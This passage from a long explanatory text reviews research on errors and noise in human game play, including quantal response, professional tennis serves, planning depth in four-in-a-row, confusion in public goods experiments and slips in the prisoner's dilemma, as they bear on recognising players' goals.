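Varying the noise from game to game accounts for most of the improvement from 82% to 97%, and the noise in players' own choices matters more than what they expect of their opponents. Some games are harder to think about. Suppose option A gives a player 17 or 30 points, depending on what the other player chooses, and option B gives 34 or 15. The averages are 23.5 and 24.5, so a player who doesn't think about the other player sees a gap of only 1 point. A player who works out that the other will probably make the choice that gives B 34 points sees a gap of 17.

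Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that go with noisier choices and combined them into an index of complexity. These include how many steps of reasoning lead to the equilibrium, how awkward the trade-offs between the options are, and how unequally the game treats the two players. In complex games, people's choices followed the difference in expected payoff less closely. The pattern held in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. These participants also took longer over the complex games (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure they had chosen well (0.24). Both correlations are modest, so the index captures only part of what people find difficult.

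A recogniser that gives each person one fixed β treats that person as equally erratic in every game. Suppose it estimates a player's β as 0.2 from easy games, and the player then moves to a hard game where the true value is 0.05. The player chooses an option that is worth 10 points more than the alternative under one goal and 10 points less under another. With equal priors, the recogniser gives the first goal a posterior of 0.88, when it should be 0.62. After three such choices, the posterior is 0.998, when it should be 0.82. Each further move makes the recogniser more confident and the error in β more harmful.

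Goeree and Holt's data suggest that β can depend even on a player's role. If everyone correctly anticipated the other side's choices, the estimated β in the game with 320 is about 0.28 for the row players and 0.045 for the column players. Roles were assigned at random, so the row players were presumably no better at reasoning. The estimates are rough, with 25 people in each role, and they depend on the assumed beliefs. If the row players expected the column players to choose Left and Right equally often, their β drops to about 0.03 in that game and 0.14 in the game with 44, which is still about a fivefold difference between two games with the same rules.

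People surely differ too, as the gap between amateur and elite chess players shows. Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games rather than between people, so their results don't rule out a stable personal component. But the results do mean that a recogniser should estimate β for a person in a particular kind of game, and be cautious about applying that estimate to another kind.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

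The people in these experiments played unfamiliar games for small sums, with a bonus of at most 50 cents in Zhu and colleagues' study. Perhaps experts with much more at stake would play closer to equilibrium. Professional tennis is a good test, because a serve resembles matching pennies. The server aims left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which.

Unpredictable serving is optimal here, so a recogniser shouldn't count the variation between serves as error. Equilibrium requires serves to the left and to the right to win equally often, because if serves to the left won more points, the server should aim left more often. The receiver keeps the rates equal by covering each side just enough.

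Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, tested this with ball-tracking records of nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Their test includes a random draw, so they ran it many times. For men's first serves, no run rejected equal win rates at the usual 5% threshold. For women, 45% of runs rejected them on first serves and 16% on second serves. These rejections came from matches in which the receiver was ranked in the lower half, where the test clearly rejected equilibrium. The same test always rejected equilibrium for a well-known laboratory experiment with only 5,250 choices, so the professionals came much closer to equilibrium than ordinary participants do.

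Equilibrium also requires the direction of each serve to be independent of earlier serves, but both male and female professionals showed patterns across successive serves. The patterns were stronger among women, and among men they were stronger for lower-ranked players.

The evidence from football supports the theory but is thinner. Gauriot and colleagues describe a study of 459 penalties in France and Italy that matched several of the theory's broad predictions, including that kickers aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. In another study, of 1,417 penalties, Palacios-Huerta could reject equal scoring rates on the two sides for only 2 of 22 kickers. But such tests can easily miss a real difference. For a kicker who has taken 30 penalties, half to each side, and scored 80% of them, a gap of 15 percentage points between the sides would arise by chance about three times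 in ten. Kickers also seldom face the same goalkeeper twice, so researchers must pool contests that may have different equilibria.

However, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, rejected equal win rates across serve directions for most of the elite servers they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They had added serves aimed at the receiver's body to the analysis, allowed a serve's success to depend on where the previous two went, and looked at the chance of winning a whole service game instead of a single point. They estimated that the best possible choice of directions would have raised Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%.

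That figure assumes that Djokovic would keep returning serve the same way, which he surely wouldn't for long. It also looks larger than the underlying mistakes because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to winning 55% goes from winning 50% of service games to about 62%. Still, the study weakens the case that top professionals play equilibrium. It also makes patterns in successive serves harder to interpret, since such patterns can be part of an equilibrium if repeating a serve changes how well it works.

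Anderson, Rosen and colleagues attribute the lost points mainly to wrong beliefs. The servers chose close to the best directions given what they seemed to believe about each player's strengths, but they underestimated how well some serves would do. This error is systematic and wouldn't average out over a long match, so a recogniser would be wrong to treat it as noise.

Skill in one game may not carry over to another either. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that professional footballers also play equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate this, and Wooders argued that the original data did not fit equilibrium. An error model fitted to a professional's serves may therefore poorly predict how the same person plays cards.

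### Can quantal response be wrong?

Quantal response often fits experimental data well. But in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the theory's general form can fit any pattern of choices in any single game, so a good fit is then no evidence for the theory.

The general form assumes that players see each option's expected payoff plus a random error that averages zero, and choose whichever option looks best. One particular distribution of the errors gives the softmax rule, but others can give very different behaviour. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example with two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 2. Suppose the player always sees the better option's value correctly, but overestimates the worse one by 2 with probability 0.9 and underestimates it by 18 with probability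 0.1. These errors average zero, yet the player picks the worse option nine times in ten.

Haile and colleagues showed that some distribution of disturbances will fit any choice frequencies in a single game, even if the disturbances to different options must be independent or must all have the same distribution. Watching the same game a thousand times therefore doesn't help. Requiring both conditions together does rule out some frequencies.

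If every pattern of choices is compatible with every set of payoffs, an observer can learn nothing about what a player values from their choices in a single game. A recogniser that put no limits on the player's errors would finish with the same probabilities for each goal that it started with.

Goeree and colleagues, replying to an early draft of this argument, proposed conditions on how players' choices can respond to payoffs. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and that chance must change smoothly with payoffs. An option must become more likely when its payoff rises and the others stay fixed, and options with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than options with lower ones. These conditions are enough to prove, without assuming the softmax rule or any other particular formula, that raising the row player's payoff for Top and Left in matching pennies makes that player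 choose Top more often.

In the game with 320, they also require the row player to choose Top at least half the time and the column player to choose Left between one eighth and one half of the time. These ranges cover only 3/16 of the possible combinations of choice frequencies, and the observed frequencies, 96% Top and 16% Left, fall inside them.

The most important condition is that players are more likely to choose better options, and it could fail. People may choose a worse option more often if they judge its value very erratically and the better option's value precisely. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. But a player who consistently misunderstands the rules would also break the condition, and a recogniser relying on it would infer the wrong goal.

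Haile and colleagues prefer to test quantal response across games, assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong if errors grow with the stakes, and Zhu and colleagues' finding that noise depends on the game also casts doubt on it. But letting β change freely from game to game would bring back much of the flexibility that the restrictions were meant to remove. A workable compromise is to let β depend only on features of the game that the recogniser can calculate beforehand, as the complexity index does. An awkward choice can then still count against a goal, because the recogniser can't assume extra noise afterwards to explain it.

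## Limited look-ahead and lapses of attention

Board games require planning, unlike one-shot games, in which each player makes a single choice. A player may stop calculating one move too soon or fail to notice a threat already on the board. Chess records contain many such errors, but networks like Maia predict moves without modelling the steps a player takes to reach them.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) models those steps in a simpler game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line, in any direction, wins. The game is quick to learn, but it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so players benefit from looking ahead.

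### How the model chooses a move

The model describes a planner, the process that turns a player's goal into moves. The planner starts with a rough evaluation of a position, which counts four patterns (adjacent pairs, separated pairs, threes with the fourth square empty, and completed fours) and gives credit for pieces near the centre. Each pattern has a weight, and the score is the player's weighted total minus the opponent's. Another parameter adjusts the weights according to whose turn it is, because the player to move can complete a three and win at once, but can also still block an opponent's three.

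The program then looks ahead by best-first search, which always explores the line of play that currently seems best for both sides. Suppose Black has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The program explores the first and finds three replies for White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move's score falls to 0.3. The second move, at 1.8, now looks better, so the program explores it next.

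At every step the program also discards any move whose score falls too far below the best alternative. This pruning saves effort but can remove a good move that looks bad at first. After each round of search, the program has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the move with the highest score.

So far the program errs only because its evaluation is crude and its search is short. Van Opheusden and colleagues added three sources of randomness:

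- Every score includes a random error, so the same position may look slightly better or worse each time.
- Before each move, the program randomly ignores some patterns at particular places on the board, and it goes on ignoring them throughout that search. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret this as a lapse of attention.
- Occasionally the program skips all of this and plays a random move.

The full model has ten adjustable numbers, which van Opheusden and colleagues estimated separately for each player from that player's moves.

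### An overlooked win

Suppose Black has pieces on the last three squares of the bottom row. The square to their left is empty, and White has the square beyond it. Black can win immediately by filling the gap. Let a pair be worth 1 point, a three 4 points and a completed four 30, and let the program prune any move that scores more than 5 points below the best. The only other move worth considering is in the middle of the board, where it would make two new pairs. Leaving out the random errors and the credit for central squares, the scores are:

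| Black's move | Score if the program counts the four | Score if it overlooks the four |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap and win | 30 | 0 |
| Play in the middle | 6 | 6 |

The middle move scores 6 because it keeps the three and adds two pairs. Filling the gap would win, but it scores 0 when the program overlooks the four, because a three counts only while its fourth square is empty. The program prunes the winning move for being 6 points behind, and it checks for finished games only after pruning. Black therefore plays in the middle, and White fills the gap.

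An observer who sees the winning square will find Black's move pointless, but it was the best move by the program's count. With a pruning limit of 7 points, the search would have kept the winning move and the program would have detected the win. An overlooked pattern therefore does not always lead to a mistake.

People make mistakes like this one. In *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning*, an earlier version of the study, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) looked for moves that the model could explain only if the player had overlooked a pattern. Typically the player had failed to complete four in a row or to block the opponent from doing so. For five of these moves, they had recordings of the player's eye movements. In four, the player never looked at the square that mattered, and in the fifth the player looked at it but spent more time looking elsewhere. The five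 positions were chosen for being extreme, so they cannot show how often this happens, but they do support interpreting these errors as lapses of attention.

### Testing the model

Forty people played one another without a time limit, making about 137 moves each. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to four fifths of each player's moves, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every move. The model predicted 40.8% of moves correctly, while a random guess among 25 empty squares would be right 4% of the time.

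They also asked 30 observers to watch 180 short clips of play, half from games between people and half from games between copies of the model. The observers identified the source correctly 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most observers were wrong about 63 of the clips. This is a fairly lenient test, because the observers had played the game for only an hour and the clips averaged about nine moves.

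Response times and eye movements are stronger evidence, because van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to moves alone. For these tests they added a rule that ends the search when the preferred move has stayed the same for some time. The amount the model searched then predicted how long people took to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model considered matched the squares people looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. The match was closest for the next move or two but extended to moves seven steps ahead.

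In another test, people chose between two moves in deliberately difficult positions. The model predicted 58.6% of their choices, about 3.6 percentage points more than a program that always picked the objectively better move and chose at random when the two were equal.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested many variations of the model. Removing the search or the overlooked patterns made the predictions slightly worse. The full model gave the moves people played a geometric mean probability of about 0.142, compared with 0.138 without search and 0.135 without overlooked patterns. These gaps are convincing over thousands of moves, but on a single move, a player who looks ahead and one who doesn't will usually choose the same move. Only certain positions reveal the difference. In one, the move that looks best without search loses, while the move chosen with search draws through a forced sequence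 of ten moves.

### What improves with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. A player who gains 90 points should score about 63% against their earlier self.

To explain the gain, van Opheusden and colleagues reduced the fitted model to three measures. Planning depth is the length of the line of play the program rates highest when it stops searching, counting both sides' moves. The drop rate is the chance of overlooking any given pattern. The quality of evaluation is the correlation between a position's score before any search and its result with perfect play.

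| Measure | Change over five sessions | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | about one move deeper | +36 (± 11) |
| Drop rate | from about 21% to 16% | +46 (± 12) |
| Quality of evaluation | slightly worse | −7 (± 4) |

Lapses of attention thus mattered at least as much as shallow search. The three effects add up to about 75 of the 90 points gained, although the 90 is uncertain by about 26. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared players within each session to estimate how much greater strength went with deeper search or fewer lapses, then applied those estimates to the changes over time. The breakdown is therefore valid only if the differences between strong and weak players also explain how one player improves.

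Planning and attention may not be separate skills either. Players who had completed the five sessions and people who had never played both reconstructed boards from memory. In one position, the experienced players correctly placed a three-in-a-row 84% of the time, compared with 42% for the newcomers. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in these patterns more easily can evaluate more positions per second and so search deeper. The experienced players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking can't explain their extra depth.

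In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. People planned about 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but played no better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more, with a drop rate about 4 percentage points higher. If both changes affected ratings as they did in the five-session experiment, the extra depth would add about 21 points and the extra lapses would subtract about 34.

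It is unclear why people would overlook more when they have more time. The time limits also changed behaviour less than their lengths suggest, since people used only a few seconds on average even when they had 20. Still, a recogniser shouldn't assume that a player who searches deeper will make fewer mistakes.

The main results held outside the laboratory. Van Opheusden and colleagues analysed the first 100 games of 1,000 people who played a version of four-in-a-row on a mobile app. Ratings and planning depth rose with practice, and the drop rate fell. Evaluation improved too, perhaps because these players started with a worse sense of which patterns matter than the laboratory players did. The sample includes only people who chose to play at least 100 games, so it may not represent those who gave up early.

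### Short look-ahead compared with random choice

A player with short look-ahead can consistently and confidently choose the wrong move. Suppose a position offers two moves. One builds a strong threat but leads to a forced loss five moves later, and the other leads to a draw. A player who looks three moves ahead doesn't see the loss and scores the first move at 5 and the second at 2. Even if each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, as in the four-in-a-row model, this player chooses the losing move 98% of the time.

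The softmax rule can't produce this pattern if the recogniser applies it to the true results. The losing move is worse, so the rule gives it a probability of at most one half, which it reaches only when β is zero. If the player meets ten positions like this and goes wrong in all of them, short look-ahead gives that record a probability of 0.84, while the softmax rule gives it at most one in a thousand. A recogniser that can adjust only β will infer that the player moves at random, and will predict random moves in easy positions where this player does well.

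A recogniser could still use the exponential formula by applying it to the scores as the player sees them, as recognisers built on limited search do. This requires an estimate of how far ahead the player looks.

Chess mistakes often follow long thought, but the player may also make the losing move quickly. In the model with the added stopping rule, search ends early when one move stays clearly ahead, and a trap beyond the player's horizon doesn't affect that lead.

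Lapses of attention repeat less reliably than errors caused by a short horizon, because the program selects anew what to ignore on every turn. With a drop rate of 20%, it overlooks the same pattern twice in a row only 4% of the time. This independence is an assumption, and someone who hasn't noticed a diagonal may well keep missing it for the rest of the game, which would make the lapse as persistent as a short horizon.

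The model also varies the length of search at random from move to move, so a player who usually falls into a trap will sometimes see it. A version that always searched to the same depth predicted people's moves about equally well, so we can't tell from the data how steady a person's look-ahead is.

### How far ahead do people look?

The model fits individual players best with a planning depth of 4 to 6 moves, which van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. They caution that random errors accumulate along a line of play, making the program's plans for later moves vague, and that the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled, which people tend not to do. Adding the stopping rule lowers the estimated depth, but the rule's threshold can't be inferred from moves alone.

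People may also use patterns that the model leaves out, and players who are better at spotting those patterns could then appear to search deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues can't rule this out. However, stronger players searched deeper in every version of the model where depth could vary, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.71. The finding that depth increases with skill is therefore much more reliable than any specific estimate of how many moves ahead people search.

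Later research suggests that planning depth also depends on the situation. *Human planning in stochastic environments* reports that people planned less deeply as their surroundings became more random, and that they simplified the problem by acting as if nothing were random. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) found that people adapt how they plan to the problem, roughly making the best use of limited mental effort but departing from this in some systematic ways. A short search may therefore be a sensible way to save effort, and a player's depth in one game may be a poor predictor of their depth in the next.

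*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) describes how people reason about a game they have never played by running quick simulations that explore little of the tree of possible moves. This fits the idea that people look further ahead as they gain experience. But it fits poorly with estimates that people in their first session of four-in-a-row look about five moves ahead, which is another reason to distrust the absolute estimates of depth.

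Nobody can observe a person's search directly, but some language models write out their reasoning before they move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 9,696 of these reasoning traces from 14 language models playing four-in-a-row and extracted the moves considered in each. The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model.

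Chen and colleagues then predicted the chosen moves by applying the softmax rule to pattern counts like those in the human model. For every language model they analysed, the predictions were better when based only on the position after the first move. For people, by contrast, including the search of deeper positions had improved predictions.

Chen and colleagues also edited the written reasoning of three language models and let each choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the passages about that move's immediate consequences cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. These models, at least, can therefore look ahead without acting on what they find. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the models' search depths too closely with people's, since they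 read the models' searches from text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's searches from their moves.

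## When confusion looks like a motive

In rated chess and four-in-a-row, researchers can reasonably assume that players want to win, so they only have to explain the mistakes. Economists who study social motives don't know the goal in advance. They infer whether people care about fairness or the welfare of strangers from choices that cost the chooser money. If some of those choices are mistakes, the economists will credit people with motives they don't have.

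### Mistakes that can only go one way

The standard experiment is the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and privately decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they gave anything. In the version that Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) used in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, three players have 20 points each, and a player who gives g points earns

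20 − g + 0.5 × (total given by all three).

A player who gives a point loses it and gets half a point back, whatever the others do. The three players together get back 1.5 points for each point given. A player who wants only money should therefore give nothing, although the group earns most if everyone gives all 20.

*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) reports that players typically give about half their money to the public good in the first round and 15–25% by the tenth. This decline can look as if people start out generous and then lose patience with one another.

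Nobody can give less than zero, so a selfish player can only err by giving too much. Someone who picks a number from 0 to 20 at random gives 10 on average, about the share that real players give in the first round. A selfish player who follows the softmax rule is less erratic but still looks generous, giving an average of 6.6 points when β is 0.2 and 1.5 points when β is 1.

Andreoni also notes that people give more when each point given brings back more. Kindness would explain this, because the gift does more good, but so would noise, because a mistaken gift loses the giver fewer points. With β at 0.2, increasing the return from 0.3 to 0.75 points raises the selfish player's average gift from 5.5 to 8.2.

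When a selfish player's best choice is in the middle of the range, mistakes in the two directions should roughly cancel. In experiments of this kind, on competing firms and on shared resources, play comes much closer to the selfish prediction. Andreoni warns that noise can hide kindness in such games. In one of Andreoni's earlier experiments, gifts in two versions of a game were both close enough to the selfish prediction to pass for selfish play, but they differed significantly from each other in the way expected if players were altruistic.

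### Removing the reason to be kind

Andreoni tried to measure confusion by changing how players earned money. Players were in groups of five, which changed each round for ten rounds, and each player had 60 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if the player gave it away.

In the Rank condition, players' cash depended on how their earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best way to make money, but gifts no longer increased the group's total pay. Andreoni therefore attributed any gifts in this condition to confusion. Because seeing one's rank might itself change behaviour, a further group of players saw their ranks but were paid their ordinary earnings. Each condition had 40 players.

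| Condition | Average share of tokens given | Players giving anything |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary earnings, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Cash depends on rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni used the 26% who gave when cash depended on rank as his measure of confusion. The gap between 57% and 26% measures kindness, and the gap between 72% and 57% could reflect either kindness or confusion. Averaging over the rounds, he attributed 43% of cooperation to kindness and 33% to confusion, and left the rest unassigned. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the last.

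These percentages count people who gave anything at all. In the same data, kindness explains only 23% of the tokens given and confusion 28%, while the cause of nearly half is undetermined. The method can also count kindness as confusion, as with one player in the Rank condition who gave nothing for half the experiment and then gave everything, to "give others a chance".

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) compared how much people gave when playing with other people and with computers. Twenty students played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. These 32 knew that their partners were computers, that the computers' gifts were fixed in advance, and how much the computers would give in the coming round. They still gave away 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. If confusion was equally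 common in both conditions, it accounts for 54% of the giving between people.

Andreoni found that confusion accounted for roughly half of cooperation, and so did Houser and Kurzban. The two estimates are more convincing together than separately because they may err in opposite directions. Paying players by rank makes the game more complicated, which may have inflated Andreoni's estimate, while playing with computers may make the incentives clearer, which would have made Houser and Kurzban's too low.

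Andreoni thought that confusion cleared up in the first five rounds and that most of the later fall in giving came from kind players becoming disappointed. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, however, declining confusion could explain the whole fall. Gifts fell from 46% to 14% of tokens when people played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with other people. If gifts to computers measure confusion, subtracting them from gifts to people leaves giving for social reasons, which would have risen from 16% to 37%. That estimate is rough because the experiment had only five human groups.

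Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in their comment on this experiment, withheld the information players needed to understand the game. Learning by these confused players accounted for 41% of the change in contributions in the ordinary game, which Bayer and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated two things players usually see together, their own earnings and other players' contributions. They concluded that contributions decline more because players learn how to earn more for themselves than because fair-minded players react to what others give.

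### Fairness towards computers

Researchers often use the strategy method to find out whether people respond to others' generosity. Each player fills in a table with how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. Many people enter larger amounts when the others give more. Economists call them conditional cooperators and usually conclude that they want a fair outcome.

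A misunderstanding can explain this pattern. Some players seem to think that giving pays if the others give too, and a selfish player with this belief would match the others to make money. Random choice can't explain the pattern, because someone filling in the table at random wouldn't give more in the rows where the others give more.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types of player when people played with computers as when they played with each other. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* puts the share of conditional cooperators at about half in this experiment and in an earlier one with computers. Players who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and the usual comprehension questions did not ensure that players understood it. Burton-Chellew writes in *New experiments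 challenge economic game assumptions* (2016) that many of these players seemed to think generosity would make them money.

These experiments had only 40 and 72 participants. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes a much larger one, in which 845 people filled in the table twice, once for three human partners and once for three computers that would choose at random. Before playing with the computers, participants had to click a button confirming that no other people were in the group.

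| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Players who never gave anything | 10% | 17% |
| Average gift, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 61 participants, or 7%, cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers. They make up about a tenth of the 638 whom the standard method would have classed as conditional cooperators. When the table started with a zero in every row, 70% of participants still changed it to give the computers something, so laziness doesn't explain the gifts.

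The 7% figure is too low an estimate of how many people care about fairness. Someone who misreads the payoffs and also cares about other people would give to both people and computers. Only 24% of those who gave to people filled in the table identically for computers.

### Habits carried over from ordinary life

Researchers who believe in social preferences have another explanation for gifts to computers. People spend their lives in groups where sharing is expected, and they may follow the same norms in a laboratory without considering who benefits. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* cites some support from an earlier study, in which people who agreed that they had treated computers "as if they were playing with humans" gave computers more.

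Other social behaviour also carries over to bots. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025), an experiment with about 2,000 participants, people still followed the crowd irrationally when they knew it was made up of bots.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training. Participants then gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed between the two. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason participants still gave to computers. At most 4% of participants misunderstood the game, as measured by the researchers' own test question.

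How many players appear confused depends heavily on the test question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others have given 30 units. The 2016 experiment had asked whether a player's most profitable gift depends on what the others give. The answer is no, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got it wrong. A player may know that giving nothing is best once the others have chosen, and still believe that a generous gift will lead the others to give more in the same round.

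People's own reports of whether they understood a game are even less informative, because people who misunderstand it often don't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. The study also found that gifts were not spread evenly over the possible amounts. This rules out purely random choice, but participants could still have shared a false belief about the game.

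Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so nobody can tell what the extra training achieved. They also cite a finding that people give less to computers when the instructions call the gifts donations instead of investments. This counts against the idea that people give to computers out of charitable habit, since the word "donation" should encourage it.

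The carry-over explanation also weakens the usual interpretation of gifts to people, as *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* argues. If a habit makes people give to computers when no one benefits, it may also make them give to strangers they will never meet again, regardless of what they want in that game.

Someone who gives because they misunderstand the payoffs should stop once they understand them, while someone who gives out of habit or kindness has no reason to. Granulo and colleagues told 45 participants that giving nothing would earn them the most, and explained why. These participants still gave an average of 7.5 points out of 20 over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 for 48 participants who received standard instructions.

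The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 3.4 points, or 1.6 after adjusting for players' beliefs and earlier choices. It therefore can't rule out that confusion causes a fifth of the giving. Participants may also not have understood the explanation, because those who received it did not answer significantly more of the comprehension questions correctly. Still, much of the giving remained when participants were told plainly what the selfish strategy was, which is hard to explain if nearly all of it was a mistake.

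People also gave more to people than to computers in Houser and Kurzban's experiment, in the 845-participant experiment and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so some social motive is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because gifts to computers were 54% as large as gifts to people in Houser and Kurzban's experiment and 89% as large in the 845-participant experiment.

### Moving the best choice

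Experimenters can also separate error from kindness by changing the game so that a selfish player earns the most by giving everything instead of nothing. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes an experiment of this kind by Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues. A kind player would also give everything in this game. People gave more than in the ordinary game, but they still held something back.

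Kümmerli and colleagues concluded that people tend to avoid extreme choices, which makes them look generous in the ordinary game and stingy in the reversed one. Alternatively, their players may still have seen the rest of the group as competitors and held back to finish ahead of them. Each gift brings the others as much as it brings the giver, but only the giver pays for it.

Noise can look like a preference when there is more room for error on one side of the best choice than on the other, even if the best choice isn't at the end of the range. Economists who measure attitudes to risk often give people a list of choices, each between a safer gamble and a riskier one. The riskier gamble gets more attractive down the list, and economists use the number of safe choices to measure how much the person dislikes risk.

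Suppose somebody who cares only about the average payoff chooses between a safer and a riskier gamble in each of 10 rows, and the safer gamble has the higher average payoff in 2 of them. If this person picks the wrong gamble one time in five, the expected number of safe choices is 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2, or 3.2, and the person seems to dislike risk. If the safer gamble has the higher average payoff in 8 rows instead, the expected number is 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2, or 6.8, and the same person seems to enjoy risk. The errors cancel on average only if the correct number of safe choices is 5.

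Earlier studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability dislike risk more. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, tested this with people from the general Danish population, using lists of choices on which random errors would bias the results in different ways. Depending on the list, people with lower ability seemed either more averse to risk or less. Andersson and colleagues concluded that ability is related to how randomly people choose, not to how they feel about risk. In an earlier version (2013), they also fitted a model that let the amount of noise differ from person to person, and found no significant link between ability and risk aversion.

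A recogniser that uses the same β for everyone would make the mistake that Andersson and colleagues describe. It would treat the most erratic people as having unusual tastes, and would infer different tastes when the options changed. Using two lists with opposite biases helps distinguish erratic choices from a real dislike of risk. Somebody who really dislikes risk might make 3 safe choices on the first list above and 9 on the second, one more than expected on each. The erratic person makes too many safe choices on one list and too few on the other.

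### When the wrong move comes out

A player can also choose the right move but have it come out wrong. Economists study such slips in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates, giving up some of their own payoff so that the other gains more, or defects and gives up nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. In the noisy version, the computer sometimes reverses a player's choice, and the other player sees only the resulting move.

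Suppose the computer randomly reverses one choice in eight, and a player thinks it equally likely that the partner always tries to cooperate or always tries to defect. A defection in the first round lowers the probability that the partner is a cooperator to 0.125. If the same defection comes after the partner has cooperated for three rounds, that probability is still 0.98, so retaliating at once would be a mistake.

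It would also be a harmful one. Two players who each try to copy the other's last move will cooperate until the first slip, and at this error rate there is a 93% chance of at least one slip within ten rounds. After a slip, the players take turns punishing each other. In the long run they cooperate only half the time, no more than if they chose by tossing coins.

But patience lets dishonest players get away with some defections. Suppose one partner always tries to cooperate, while another deliberately defects one time in eight and passes these defections off as the computer's errors. With the actual errors included, the first partner defects 12.5% of the time and the second about 22%. If a player starts by thinking the two types equally likely and then sees two defections in ten rounds, the probability that the partner is cheating rises only from 0.5 to 0.55.

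In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play repeated games of this kind. People cooperated much more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning players who used them did not retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning players tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. But players' strategies differed widely, so some may retaliate after a single bad move and others only after a long series.

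FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. It records that attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

Players know what they intended but usually have to guess what their partner did. *When Collaboration Falters, Insensitivity to How Our Actions Affect Others*, a 2025 study, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people inferred their partner's decisions from noisy outcomes. When cooperation broke down, they judged themselves too favourably. The study attributes this to insensitivity to how their own actions affected their partner.

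In a 2015 follow-up experiment, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber also let each player see which move the other had intended, though slips still changed what everyone earned. People cooperated more than when intentions were hidden, and about as much as in games without slips. Most responded only to the intended move, and they used simpler strategies based on fewer past rounds.

Some players still took the result into account. When cooperation paid well, some did not punish a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by mistake. Some also punished defections they knew were accidental when cooperation paid little.

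## What goes wrong when a recogniser assumes good play

An observer who assumes that everyone understands the public goods game will mistake confused players for kind ones. Goal recognition programs can make a similar mistake, because most of them compare a player's moves with the best plans for each goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still describes this approach as based on the assumption that the player is rational. The programs make some allowance for imperfect play, but it sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect.

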